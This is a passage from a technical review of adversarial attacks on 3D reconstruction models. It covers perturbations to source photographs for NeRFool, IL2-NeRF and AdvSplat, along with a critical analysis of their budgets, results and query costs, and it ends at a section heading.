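IBRNet has no similar protection for density, because photographs contain no density values to copy. The model has to infer where surfaces are from how well the photographs match. Horváth and Józsa note that in some generalizable NeRFs, including IBRNet, a transformer then sets the density of each sample using all the samples on the ray. A corrupted feature at one point can therefore change the density at others.

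This explanation fits the results but remains a conjecture. Testing it would require giving MVSNeRF a blending step like IBRNet's, or removing that step from IBRNet, and repeating the attack.

Fu and colleagues also argue that density matters more in scenes with complex geometry, where objects lie at very different depths. They compare "room" with "fortress", a model on a table where colour did 1.8 dB more damage to MVSNeRF than density. The evidence for this is weaker, because colour also did slightly more damage in "fern", "flowers" and "orchids", which are hardly simple shapes. Density errors also did serious damage in "fortress" despite its simple geometry. MVSNeRF lost 11.0 dB and IBRNet lost 12.4 dB, its largest loss from density in any scene. "Fortress" differed from the other scenes in the damage done by attacked colours, which was 12.8 dB for MVSNeRF.

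The derivative suggests contrast may matter more than depth. Seeing through a leaf to another green leaf changes a pixel very little, however far apart the two are. This could explain why density errors reduced quality least for both models in "leaves" and "orchids", but those scenes also had the lowest clean scores and so less quality to lose.

The swap results are also available only as PSNR scores, which may not match what a viewer notices. Under the full attack, MVSNeRF scored higher than IBRNet on PSNR but worse on SSIM (0.36 against 0.53) and LPIPS (0.57 against 0.45).

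Fu and colleagues used the finding to design a stronger attack, which adds a term that rewards errors in depth.

### Position, opacity and colour in Gaussian models

IBRNet and MVSNeRF both date from 2021, and nobody appears to have published the same swap test for a model that predicts Gaussians. The test would need to separate more than two quantities. The documentation of *gsplat* (2024), an open-source library for 3DGS, gives gradients for each Gaussian's colour, opacity, projected position and projected shape. All of these except colour affect a pixel mainly through α, so moving a Gaussian off a pixel has much the same effect there as making it transparent.

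Qiao and colleagues come closest to measuring how much colour and opacity each contribute to the damage, in their attacks on feed-forward models. They display the predicted Gaussians for two scenes and report drastic changes in both attributes, but they don't separate the effects. This should be straightforward to do for models that output one Gaussian per input pixel, because the clean and attacked Gaussians correspond one to one. A researcher could swap a single attribute between them and render again.

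Attacks on finished scenes have not settled whether errors in density do more damage than errors in colour. *ComplicitSplat* describes an earlier method, MPAM-3DGS, that changes position, scale, rotation, opacity and colour to mislead image-recognition models. The method often leaves jagged edges and misaligned geometry, but because it changes all five attributes together, these defects can't be traced to any one of them.

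Hardware faults offer some indirect evidence. In *Single-Event Upsets in 3D Gaussian Splatting Rendering*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) flipped single random bits, an error cosmic rays occasionally cause, in the stored Gaussians of four synthetic scenes. They called a flip catastrophic if it changed more than 1% of the image or produced an invalid number.

| Attribute | Share of flips that were catastrophic | Largest share of the image changed |
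|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2.78% | 99.4% |
| Base colour | 1.02% | 1.0% |
| Position | 0.004% | 1.8% |
| Opacity | 0.004% | 2.4% |

Errors in scale were by far the most dangerous. The file stores the logarithm of scale, so flipping the sign of a typical value turns −3 into 3 and makes the Gaussian about 400 times larger. The Gaussian then covers pixels where it previously had no opacity, which is equivalent to filling empty space with density. Colour ranks second, but no colour flip changed more than about 1% of the image, so nearly all the catastrophic colour errors must have been invalid numbers.

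Opacity ranks low because each flip affected one small Gaussian in a scene of 63,000 to 135,000. An attack that lowered the opacity of a whole surface could do far more damage. The preprint also contains inconsistencies, such as giving 75.7% of the image as the largest area affected by a flipped scale sign in one place and as the 99th percentile in another. Its figures are best taken as a rough ranking.

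Changing colour has more effect than changing opacity in *GuardMarkGS* (2026), a method that alters a 3DGS scene to disrupt unauthorized editing with an image-generation model. Its ablation changes one group of attributes at a time and measures how similar the edited result is to an edit of the unaltered scene, so a lower score means more disruption. Changing colour alone gave 0.963, scale and rotation 0.966, and opacity 0.973. Changing all of them gave 0.909, and leaving colour out of the full set weakened the effect more than leaving opacity out.

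That ranking doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues, because the method behind it was meant to mislead an editor while keeping the rendering close to the original. The method also holds positions fixed and takes smaller steps in opacity and base colour, because changes to these are easily visible. The smaller steps may partly explain why opacity scored poorly.

Gaussian attributes are hard to compare directly because they have different units, and there is no obvious way to equate a one-centimetre shift with a 10% change in opacity. *Quantifying and Alleviating Co-Adaptation in Sparse-View 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) adds random noise to each attribute separately. It scales the position noise by the distance to the nearest Gaussian and multiplies the scale and colour values by random factors, so equal noise settings don't mean equal changes. Fu and colleagues' swap avoids this problem because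 a single perturbation budget, set on the photographs, determines the size of both the density and colour errors.

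## Attacks on the source photographs of generalizable NeRFs

Someone who alters the source views of a generalizable NeRF can corrupt its renderings without touching the model. The three main attacks of this kind, published between 2023 and 2025, are white-box and target models from 2021 and 2022. Fu and colleagues developed NeRFool, which ruins a rendering. Horváth and Józsa steered renderings towards an image of their choice. Meng and colleagues presented IL2-NeRF as a counterpart to NeRFool with a different kind of perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues point out that NeRFool and IL2-NeRF require the camera parameters as well as the model's loss.

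### Ruining one viewpoint

The basic version of NeRFool attacks one target view at a time:

1. Choose a target view and take the source views that the model will use for it. IBRNet and GNT use the photographs nearest to the target camera, four of them in the standard test.
2. Render the target view from the clean photographs and keep the result as a reference, or "pseudo ground truth".
3. Shift every colour value in every source view by a random amount between −ε and ε.
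4. Render some of the target view's rays from the altered photographs and add up the squared differences from the reference.
5. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every colour value in the source views, and change each value in the direction that increases the sum. Clip any shift that now exceeds ε.

The attacker repeats the last two steps 500 times. In symbols, the attack maximizes

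Σᵣ ‖Ĉ(r; I + δ) − Ĉ(r; I)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where r runs over the rays of the target view, I stands for the source views, δ for the perturbations added to them, and Ĉ for the rendered colour.

The random shifts in step 3 are necessary because of the choice of reference. Without them, the altered rendering would be identical to the reference, so the squared difference would be at its minimum of zero. Its gradient there is also zero and would give the attack no direction to follow.

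The attack pushes the rendering away from the model's own clean output rather than from the real scene. This makes little difference as long as the clean rendering is close to the real scene.

Fu and colleagues use the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, for colours between 0 and 1. When a value's gradient keeps the same sign, Adam changes the value by roughly the learning rate per iteration, or about a quarter of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. A shift can therefore go from −8 to +8 in about 63 iterations, so 500 is ample. The example commands in Fu and colleagues' released code use 1,000. Meng and colleagues also used 1,000 when they ran NeRFool for comparison, and they reproduced the main result with slightly more damage than the original paper reports: 12.61 dB instead of 13.30 dB for IBRNet, and 13.87 dB instead of 14.28 dB for GNT.

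Fu and colleagues attacked all three models on the eight real scenes of LLFF, with four source views:

| Model | Clean PSNR | PSNR at 8/255 | PSNR at 16/255 | SSIM, clean to 8/255 | LPIPS, clean to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBRNet | 23.73 dB | 13.30 dB | 11.99 dB | 0.77 to 0.53 | 0.24 to 0.45 |
| GNT | 23.66 dB | 14.28 dB | 12.49 dB | 0.80 to 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| MVSNeRF | 23.24 dB | 16.57 dB | 14.91 dB | 0.78 to 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

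Most of the damage already occurs at a budget of 8/255, where people can barely see the perturbation. Doubling the budget to 16/255 raises IBRNet's squared error by about a third, and doubling it again to 32/255 adds another 12%.

Fu and colleagues call MVSNeRF the most robust of the three models and attribute this to its accurate estimate of the scene's geometry. This ranking holds only for PSNR. Under attack, MVSNeRF has the worst SSIM and LPIPS of the three, and its SSIM falls to 0.22 at 16/255. Fu and colleagues also suggest that GNT does better than IBRNet possibly because its transformer layers make it more nonlinear.

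The attack also works on isolated objects. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, IBRNet's PSNR fell from 28.78 to 12.57 dB on eight synthetic objects and from 32.90 to 12.91 dB on three objects from the DeepVoxels dataset.

NeRFool has since become a standard test. *Towards Degradation-Robust Reconstruction in Generalizable NeRF* (2024), for example, uses this kind of perturbation to evaluate GNT. NeRFool's approach also applies to newer feed-forward 3D models, though its code would need adapting. Song and colleagues write that its iterative optimization is incompatible with these models because the pipelines differ, but Qiao and colleagues successfully attacked feed-forward Gaussian models with PGD, which is also iterative.

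### The number of source views

Fu and colleagues also claim that a model becomes more vulnerable when it uses more source views, because each extra photograph gives the attacker more pixels to alter. They attacked IBRNet at 8/255 with four, six and ten source views, and altered all the views each time.

| Dataset | Source views | Clean PSNR | Attacked PSNR | Attacked SSIM | Attacked LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
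| LLFF | 4 | 23.73 dB | 13.30 dB | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| LLFF | 6 | 24.52 dB | 13.00 dB | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| LLFF | 10 | 25.13 dB | 12.86 dB | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Synthetic objects | 4 | 28.78 dB | 12.57 dB | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Synthetic objects | 6 | 29.18 dB | 14.58 dB | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Synthetic objects | 10 | 30.00 dB | 10.56 dB | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| DeepVoxels | 4 | 32.90 dB | 12.91 dB | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| DeepVoxels | 6 | 34.08 dB | 13.49 dB | 0.81 | 0.21 |
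| DeepVoxels | 10 | 34.57 dB | 11.63 dB | 0.77 | 0.27 |

On LLFF, the attack reduces PSNR by 10.43 dB with four views and by 12.27 dB with ten. Most of this 1.84 dB increase occurs because the clean rendering improves when the model has more photographs. Attacked PSNR falls by the other 0.44 dB. Fu and colleagues describe that 0.44 dB as a larger reduction in PSNR, but it is the difference between two attacked scores.

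SSIM and LPIPS show the opposite trend on LLFF. Under attack, both are better with ten views than with four, and they worsen slightly less from their clean scores. A user who expects an attack and cares about how the picture looks therefore has a mild reason to prefer ten photographs.

The other two datasets show no steady trend. Six views gave the best scores under attack on every measure, and ten gave the lowest PSNR. If the number of alterable pixels were driving the result, the damage should grow from four to six to ten views, but it does so only on LLFF and only in PSNR. Each average covers only three to eight scenes, so the claim is weakly supported.

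The attacker in this experiment also controls every photograph. Extra photographs from other people should make the attack harder, because their correct features compete with the altered ones. Horváth and Józsa tested this with their targeted attack, altering from one to all of the source views, and found that they usually had to alter a clear majority for it to work. A larger photo collection may therefore increase the risk if the attacker supplies all of it, but reduce the risk if most of it comes from others.

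### Reaching viewpoints the attacker did not choose

A perturbation made for one target view is nearly useless from others, where it raises IBRNet's squared error by only about 9%.

The attack is also limited in ordinary use, because a user who moves the camera far enough away will get a rendering from other photographs that the attacker did not alter.

NeRFool+ is Fu and colleagues' answer to the first problem. It looks for one set of perturbations that works from many cameras:

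maximize E[L_colour(P, δ) + λ·L_depth(P, δ)]

P is a randomly chosen camera pose, E is the average over these poses, L_colour is the same colour error as before, L_depth is the error in the rendered depth, and λ is its weight.

Fu and colleagues create new poses by interpolating between known camera poses. Since the reference image comes from the clean photographs, they can compute one for any pose, even where no photograph was taken. The viewpoint used to compute the gradient therefore changes during the attack. Changes to the photographs that help the attack from every viewpoint accumulate, while those that help from one viewpoint and hurt from another tend to cancel out.

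The depth term serves the same purpose, because a false surface in front of an object tends to block the view of any camera pointed through it, whereas a wrong colour can be specific to one viewing direction. The term also follows from the finding that wrong densities caused most of the damage in IBRNet.

NeRFool+ lowers the mean score across target views to about 13.7 dB. Optimizing a separate perturbation for each view lowers it to 13.30 dB, so an attacker who doesn't know where the user will put the camera does only about 0.4 dB worse. This partly restores support for the argument that shared geometry lets one attack degrade a whole scene, although the damage spreads only if the attacker optimizes for it.

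The attack is less effective on views at the edge of the sampled range than on those in the middle. Much of this is because new poses are interpolated between known ones, so they seldom land close to the outermost poses. Suppose each new position is a weighted average of four camera positions, with weights drawn uniformly from all those that add up to 1. One of the weights exceeds 0.9 in only 0.4% of draws, so the perturbations would almost never be optimized on a view close to one of the four cameras. A view in the middle also has sampled views on all sides, and the perturbations that damage those neighbours probably damage it too. An attacker could try sampling more poses near the edge or slightly beyond it, but this would somewhat weaken the attack in the middle.

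The value of the depth term is less certain than that of sampling many views. Meng, Manicke and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Material for Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs*, attacked IBRNet with different mixtures of loss terms. With colour losses alone and their largest budget, PSNR fell to 12.23 dB. When they added density and depth losses at half the weight of the colour losses, PSNR fell only to 20.30 dB. With another mixture, which combined density with three depth terms at smaller weights, it fell to 18.17 dB.

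Those terms differ from the one in NeRFool+, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it shows how a geometric loss can backfire. Each colour value in a photograph can change only by a limited amount and in one direction at a time. If the depth terms produce larger gradients than the colour terms, they will determine that direction for most pixels, even where it has little effect on the image. The attack therefore depends heavily on the weight λ, which an attacker would have to tune for each model.

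### Steering the rendering towards a chosen image

Horváth and Józsa argue that attacks like NeRFool are not much of a threat in the real world, because badly broken images are easy to recognise. They wanted renderings that look realistic but show something false. Their objection is fair where a person inspects the result, but weaker for a robot or another automated system that uses renderings or depth maps without checking for obvious artifacts.

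Their attack starts from a normal IBRNet rendering, which they edit by hand into the image they want. The edits included changing the shape of a fern, deleting part of a picture of orchids and adding an object to a room. The attack then changes the source views to bring IBRNet's rendering as close as possible to the edited image. NeRFool optimizes in the opposite direction, increasing a difference instead of reducing one.

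The loss covers the whole picture, including the unedited parts. Otherwise, the attack could wreck the background while inserting the false object.

The version that changes all pixels slightly used 1,000 iterations of a signed-gradient method with momentum and set ε to 0.01. If ε limits the total change, as it usually does in this method, no colour value moves by more than about 2.5 steps out of 255, which is less than a third of NeRFool's usual limit. Another version used adversarial patches, which are small squares whose pixels can take any value. The patches ranged from 2 × 2 to 20 × 20 pixels and were placed in the centre of each photograph, away from the edited region.

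They ran the attack ten times on each of ten scenes and measured the average distance between the rendering and the attacker's edited image. As a rule of thumb, they counted a distance below 0.015 as success and one above 0.020 as failure. In the table below, PSNR and SSIM also compare the rendering with the edited image, so high scores mean the attack worked. All rows use ten source views and patches of 20 × 20 pixels.

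| Attack | Altered views | Distance | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to all pixels | 2 | 0.022 | 19.75 dB | 0.537 |
| Small changes to all pixels | 4 | 0.016 | 21.83 dB | 0.841 |
| Small changes to all pixels | 10 | 0.011 | 24.72 dB | 0.910 |
| Patch | 2 | 0.022 | 18.43 dB | 0.588 |
| Patch | 4 | 0.017 | 21.60 dB | 0.792 |
| Patch | 10 | 0.011 | 24.33 dB | 0.903 |

Both versions of the attack clearly succeed when all ten photographs are altered and fail when only two are. The result for four is harder to interpret. Horváth and Józsa say that patch attacks generally worked once at least four of the ten photographs contained a large enough patch, but also that an attack fails until it covers most of the views. The measured distance of 0.017 lies between their two thresholds, so "partly successful" is probably the best description.

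They conclude that renderings stay reliable when most of the photographs are untouched, but the SSIM scores cast doubt on this. They describe their edits as small, so a rendering from clean photographs should match the edited image almost perfectly outside the edited area and score well above 0.537. Unless that score is a misprint, altering two photographs damaged a large part of the picture, even though it failed to produce the desired object. An attacker who controls only a few photographs may still be able to spoil the image, even if they can't choose what appears in it. Publishing the clean rendering's score against the edited image would show whether the attack caused this damage.

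Surprisingly, the patches changed parts of the image far from where they were. In the earlier pinhole example, a changed pixel can affect only a thin line of the rendering, plus a margin because each feature is computed from an area of the photograph. The encoder is the most plausible cause of changes further away, since it combines information from a wide area of the photograph.

These patches could not yet be reproduced as a sticker on a wall. Horváth and Józsa optimized the patch separately for each photograph, so its colours could differ between views, and they kept it in the centre of the image wherever the camera was. A real sticker has one set of colours, and its position and shape in the image change as the camera moves. An attacker would also have to print the colours accurately and cope with changes in lighting.

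The results cover one rendered view per attack and do not include depth maps. NeRFool's one-view perturbations worked poorly from other cameras, so a false object made this way may well vanish when the user moves. To keep it in place, an attacker would need geometrically consistent edited images of the object from many viewpoints. Making them is much more work than drawing on one picture, although software that renders a 3D model into each view could do it.

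### IL2-NeRF and the size of its perturbation

Meng and colleagues set out to attack generalizable NeRFs under an L2 budget, which limits the total change to a photograph:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + ⋯ + δₙ²) ≤ ε

Here δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to the photograph's n colour values. IL2-NeRF was run at several values of ε and compared with NeRFool at 8/255 on the LLFF scenes. Both attacks used four source views and 1,000 iterations. The scores below are for IBRNet.

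| Attack | ε | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeRFool | 8 | 12.61 dB | 0.510 | 0.468 |
| IL2-NeRF | 8 | 21.92 dB | 0.754 | 0.259 |
| IL2-NeRF | 16 | 20.41 dB | 0.731 | 0.283 |
| IL2-NeRF | 64 | 15.93 dB | 0.609 | 0.403 |
| IL2-NeRF | 128 | 13.95 dB | 0.510 | 0.492 |
| IL2-NeRF | 256 | 12.23 dB | 0.399 | 0.579 |

At an ε of 256, IL2-NeRF does slightly more damage than NeRFool on average and produces a lower PSNR in five of the eight scenes. The gap is wider on GNT, where PSNR is 12.47 dB under IL2-NeRF and 13.87 dB under NeRFool. Meng and colleagues conclude from such results that L2 attacks can outperform L∞ attacks on these models.

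The visible damage is also consistent with wrong geometry. In the DeepVoxels scenes at an ε of 64, Meng and colleagues saw an armchair's headrest grow, a cube's sides separate at the corners and a vase shift to the left.

The paper presents a combination of eight losses as one of its technical contributions. But according to the supplement, the main results use only the two colour losses, each with a weight of 1. The other six, which cover density, depth and consistency between views, have a weight of zero. The attack in the table is therefore closer to NeRFool than the paper's description suggests. The remaining difference is the perturbation budget, so the comparison depends on what an ε of 256 allows.

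Meng and colleagues argue that even a large ε under L2 means a smaller change per pixel than an ε of 8 under L∞. This would be true if ε limited the L2 norm on the 0 to 255 scale. A photograph in these tests has about 2.3 million colour values, so changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 norm of 8 × √2,300,000, or about 12,100. An L2 budget of 256 is 47 times smaller. It would let an attacker change only 1,024 values by 8 steps each, or every value by 0.17 steps, a change that would be lost when the photograph was saved in an ordinary 8-bit format. It would be extraordinary for such a small change to cause this much damage.

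The algorithm in the paper does not enforce such a limit. Each iteration has three parts:

- It adds α·sign(g/‖g‖₂) to the perturbation, where g is the gradient and α the step size. Dividing a gradient by its length doesn't change any signs, so this is the ordinary PGD step for an L∞ budget.
- It measures the L2 length of that step and adds this length, a single number, to every value of the previous perturbation. Taken literally, this brightens the whole photograph evenly and discards the direction of the gradient. The text says that the step is normalized, so the formula may be missing a division.
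- It clips the perturbation with clip(δ, −ε, ε), which limits each colour value separately. An L2 limit would instead shrink the whole perturbation when it is too long, by multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

The starting point has the same problem because the algorithm draws each colour shift at random between −ε and ε. With 2.3 million values, the resulting L2 norm is nearly 900 times ε.

If the clip works as printed, on the 0 to 255 scale, an ε of 256 imposes no limit, because any pixel could change to any value. Comparing this attack with NeRFool at an ε of 8 would therefore not show which is better.

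The printed algorithm may not be what produced the results, however. With a clip of 8 on each value, IL2-NeRF would have the same budget as NeRFool and should do similar damage, but IBRNet still scored 21.92 dB. A third possibility is that the program does limit the L2 norm, but with colours between 0 and 1. The three readings have very different consequences:

| What ε limits | Typical change per value at ε = 256 | Compared with 8 steps everywhere | Does it fit the mild damage at ε = 8? |
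|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm, colours from 0 to 255 | 0.17 steps | 47 times smaller | Unlikely, since the typical change would be 0.005 steps |
| L2 norm, colours from 0 to 1 | 43 steps | 5 times larger | Yes, the typical change would be 1.3 steps |
| Each colour value, as printed | Up to the full range | Unlimited | No, the budget would equal NeRFool's |

The middle reading fits the published scores best, though it is still an inference. If it is correct, IL2-NeRF needed a change more than five times as large as NeRFool's to do slightly more damage, which would make NeRFool a much more efficient attack.

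The L2 distances that Meng and colleagues report are between the clean images and the model's renderings from altered photographs, so they measure the damage and not the perturbation. They average 361 for NeRFool and range from 130 to 375 for IL2-NeRF. They are the PSNR results in another form. For NeRFool on the scene "flower", a PSNR of 14.43 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.190, and the distance is 288. For IL2-NeRF on "orchids" at an ε of 256, the error is 0.319 and the distance is 484. Both distances are about 1,517 times the error, and 1,517 is the square root of 2.3 million, the number of colour values (this is also where the figure for the size of the photographs comes from). A lower distance here means only that the attack did less harm, although Meng and colleagues treat it as better.

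They also compare the altered photographs by eye at ε = 8, and the changes from IL2-NeRF look smoother and fainter than those from NeRFool. However, IL2-NeRF barely damages the rendering at this setting, and the comparison doesn't show how the photographs look at ε = 256. Meng's *3D Security Alert*, a guest post for a website about radiance fields, nevertheless describes the perturbation as "well below perceptible thresholds". The post also warns about changes to a single source image, although the algorithm perturbs every source image.

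Another of their experiments makes it unclear how much the optimization contributes. With ε at 128, they reduced the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 and then lower, and PSNR fell from 13.95 dB to 10.47 dB, below the score at an ε of 256. At the lowest rate, 0.001, a thousand gradient steps as printed in the paper could together move a colour value by at most one level out of 255. IBRNet still dropped to about 10 dB on seven of the eight scenes. If the gradient steps were really that small, almost all of this damage came from the initial random noise. But the eighth scene, "room", kept 25.50 dB, which should have been impossible with noise of that strength, so this explanation is incomplete too.

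The experiments therefore show that larger perturbations do more damage, but not that an L2 attack outperforms NeRFool. Meng and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can test whether it does. They would need to record the L2 norm and the largest change to any pixel value for every altered photograph, compare the two attacks with both measures matched, and include a run with random noise of the same size.

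## Attacks on models that predict Gaussians or geometry in one pass

Altered photographs can also corrupt the output of the newer feed-forward models. AdvSplat (Qiao et al., March 2026) is a set of attacks on DepthSplat, NoPoSplat and AnySplat, which predict Gaussians. MVAP-G (Song et al., August 2026) makes VGGT predict wrong geometry.

### What the models take in and predict

All four models take photographs of a scene, but only DepthSplat also needs the camera poses.

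| Model | Needs poses? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | Yes | Gaussians, placed with the help of a pretrained network that estimates depth from single images |
| NoPoSplat | No | Gaussians in the coordinate system of an input camera |
| AnySplat | No | Gaussians and camera poses together; it then merges Gaussians that fall in the same small cube of space |
| VGGT | No | Camera poses, a depth map for each photograph and a point cloud, but no Gaussians |

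AnySplat merges Gaussians, so their number depends on the scene, but it can't exceed the number of input pixels. An attack that tries to slow AnySplat down could therefore at most prevent this merging.

Models that work without given camera poses, such as NoPoSplat and AnySplat, can fail in an additional way because they have to infer from the altered photographs how the views fit together. DepthSplat is given its camera positions, so changing the photographs can't move them. Qiao and colleagues found that an attack on pose-free models can shift the whole coordinate system, so that the requested camera shows the scene from a noticeably different viewpoint. This lowers PSNR even if the picture is sharp, because every object is in the wrong place.

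### Standard PGD

Qiao and colleagues first attacked the three Gaussian models with full access to their weights. They gave each model two photographs per scene, altered both, and ran 50 PGD steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. The attack maximizes

L = MSE(I, Î) + 0.05 · LPIPS(I, Î)

where I stands for the altered photographs, Î for the model's renderings from the same camera positions, and MSE for the mean squared error.

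Unlike NeRFool, this attack needs no random starting noise. Its loss compares the model's output with the photographs themselves, which the model never reproduces perfectly, so the gradient is usable from the first step.

The loss covers only the cameras that took the photographs, but renderings from new positions also collapse, as expected when every view comes from the same Gaussians. So the attacker doesn't have to sample many viewpoints the way NeRFool+ does.

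The attack did severe damage on both test datasets, RE10K and DL3DV:

| Model | Dataset | PSNR, clean to attacked | SSIM, clean to attacked | LPIPS, clean to attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | RE10K | 21.09 to 6.82 dB | 0.710 to 0.223 | 0.228 to 0.594 |
| NoPoSplat | RE10K | 22.50 to 8.82 dB | 0.781 to 0.268 | 0.165 to 0.692 |
| AnySplat | RE10K | 18.94 to 10.20 dB | 0.672 to 0.422 | 0.271 to 0.658 |
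| DepthSplat | DL3DV | 22.21 to 6.54 dB | 0.785 to 0.202 | 0.165 to 0.625 |
| NoPoSplat | DL3DV | 21.91 to 11.44 dB | 0.745 to 0.249 | 0.173 to 0.634 |
| AnySplat | DL3DV | 19.34 to 14.43 dB | 0.639 to 0.427 | 0.285 to 0.523 |

A PSNR of 6.82 dB corresponds to a typical error of 116 on the 0–255 colour scale. A plain mid-grey image scores at least 6.02 dB on any scene, because no colour value can be wrong by more than half the range, and it would score several decibels higher on most photographs. DepthSplat's attacked renderings are therefore often less accurate than a plain grey image.

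AnySplat's PSNR fell the least, especially on DL3DV. Merging Gaussians may average out some of the errors from neighbouring pixels, but the experiment doesn't isolate that step. AnySplat also had the lowest clean PSNR, so it had less room to fall.

These models are no longer the best available. *SplatAnything* (2026) compares a newer generation of models across seven datasets. With four input photographs, DepthSplat averages 15.60 dB and AnySplat 12.68 dB, while YoNoSplat, a newer model that needs no camera poses, averages 18.23 dB. AdvSplat's results don't establish whether the newer models are as fragile.

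### Searching without access to the weights

The two black-box attacks in AdvSplat work by trial and error, and a pair of 256 × 256 photographs has 393,216 colour values that could be changed. Qiao and colleagues make the search smaller by trying only smooth changes.

They divide each photograph into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. For a block B (one colour channel at a time), the strengths of the patterns are

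F = C B Cᵀ, with C_{k,i} = γ(k) · cos(π(i + ½)k / 8)

where i is the position of a pixel along one side of the block, k is the frequency of the wave, both run from 0 to 7, and γ(k) is a scaling factor. The first coefficient in F gives the average brightness of the block. The coefficients next to it describe slow changes across the block, and those furthest away describe fine texture. The attacks search only the 3 × 3 coefficients of lowest frequency, 9 out of 64, and then convert the result back to pixels. For the pair of photographs, this leaves 55,296 numbers.

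The first attack estimates the gradient from pairs of queries. In each iteration it draws 40 random patterns of low-frequency noise, u₁ to u₄₀, and computes

∇L ≈ (1 / 80σ) Σₘ (L⁺ₘ − L⁻ₘ) uₘ

Here σ is the noise strength, and L⁺ₘ and L⁻ₘ are the losses with pattern m added and subtracted. A pattern gets a positive weight if it raises the loss and a negative weight if it lowers it. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step with this estimate.

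Forty patterns give only a very rough estimate of the gradient. If the loss is close to linear over such small changes, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about √(40/D), where D is the number of values to search. A perfect match would be 1, but the similarity is about 0.010 for all the colour values and 0.027 for the low-frequency coefficients (compared with only the low-frequency part of the true gradient). Each step therefore goes only slightly in the right direction, and the attack takes 10,000 steps.

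However, the finished perturbation also contains high frequencies. The PGD step keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which turns a smooth wave into a pattern with hard edges, and those edges introduce the high frequencies.

The second attack uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that needs no gradient. In each iteration it draws 40 candidate perturbations from a normal distribution, ranks them by the loss they cause and keeps the best 20. Their weighted average becomes the centre of the next distribution. CMA-ES normally also adapts how widely it searches in each direction, but with the learning rates in the published algorithm, the variances for a 256 × 256 photograph would change by well under 1% over all 10,000 iterations. The attack therefore mostly averages the best candidates and adjusts one overall step size.

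Both attacks did large damage at 8/255, as the LPIPS scores on RE10K show:

| Model | Clean | Estimated gradients | Evolutionary search | PGD with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.417 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.588 | 0.561 | 0.658 |

The better black-box attack raised LPIPS 96% as much as PGD did on DepthSplat, 82% as much on AnySplat and 73% as much on NoPoSplat. The damage on DL3DV was smaller but followed the same pattern. The evolutionary search raised NoPoSplat's LPIPS from 0.173 to 0.439, and the estimated gradients raised AnySplat's from 0.285 to 0.502.

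NoPoSplat is the only model on which the evolutionary search did better. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to NoPoSplat's training on a mixture of two datasets, which they say gives it a larger capacity and makes its gradients harder to estimate. But training on more data doesn't by itself make a network larger, so the explanation is incomplete.

### What the queries would cost

The gradient-based attack makes two queries for each of 40 patterns in each of 10,000 iterations, or 800,000 queries for one pair of photographs. The evolutionary search makes 400,000 because it tests each candidate only once.

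An attacker could run that many passes on their own hardware. *DepthSplat* (2024) reports a running time of 0.083 seconds for two photographs, so 800,000 passes would take about 18 hours and 400,000 about 9. But an attacker who can run the model on their own machine usually has its weights too, and could then do more damage within minutes using 50 steps of PGD.

The black-box attacks matter only for models that a company keeps on its servers, where cost is a serious obstacle. If a service charged one cent per reconstruction, attacking a single pair of photographs would cost $8,000 with estimated gradients or $4,000 with the evolutionary search. At one request per second, the first attack would take nine days and the second nearly five.

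Any ordinary limit on requests per account would stop this attack. A provider could also notice hundreds of thousands of uploads of almost the same two photographs. The attack estimates gradients from small differences between pairs of results, so a service that compresses its input or output might hide those differences. Qiao and colleagues ran all their tests on their own server with four graphics cards, not against a commercial service.

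An attack may need fewer queries than the published settings use. The low-frequency search reached a higher loss than a search over all pixels with the same number of samples. An attacker could also stop early and accept less damage. A plot of rendering quality against the number of queries would show how few queries an attack needs.

Qiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who uploads photographs altered in this way to the internet, where other people download them and get poor reconstructions. The experiments always altered both input photographs, so the victim would have to use both. The perturbation would also have to survive resizing and JPEG compression. JPEG uses the same 8 × 8 transform and discards mostly fine texture, which may help a low-frequency attack survive, but AdvSplat does not test this.

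### Perturbations from a different model

An attacker could avoid the queries by computing the perturbation on a public model and hoping that it also works on the private one. Qiao and colleagues tried this on RE10K with every pairing of their three models:

| Model attacked | Perturbation computed on | PSNR, clean to attacked | LPIPS, clean to attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | NoPoSplat | 21.09 to 20.32 dB | 0.228 to 0.406 |
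| DepthSplat | AnySplat | 21.09 to 20.10 dB | 0.228 to 0.294 |
| NoPoSplat | DepthSplat | 22.50 to 22.36 dB | 0.165 to 0.310 |
| NoPoSplat | AnySplat | 22.50 to 22.02 dB | 0.165 to 0.265 |
| AnySplat | DepthSplat | 18.94 to 18.15 dB | 0.271 to 0.440 |
| AnySplat | NoPoSplat | 18.94 to 17.86 dB | 0.271 to 0.454 |

PSNR falls by at most 1.1 dB, and the renderings look largely intact. Qiao and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks are infeasible for these models.

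The LPIPS scores make that conclusion look too strong. Perturbations computed on NoPoSplat raised DepthSplat's LPIPS by about half as much as a direct attack did. Some of this increase may be noise that DepthSplat copied from the photographs into the rendering. Without a comparison run using random noise of the same size, it is hard to tell whether the attack transferred weakly or not at all.

The test also used only one substitute model at a time. An attacker could optimize the perturbation against several models together, hoping to find weaknesses they share.

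Wang and colleagues report that their attack on structure-from-motion transfers much better, because many reconstruction systems depend on this first step. NoPoSplat, AnySplat and VGGT don't use structure-from-motion.

### When a worse picture scores higher

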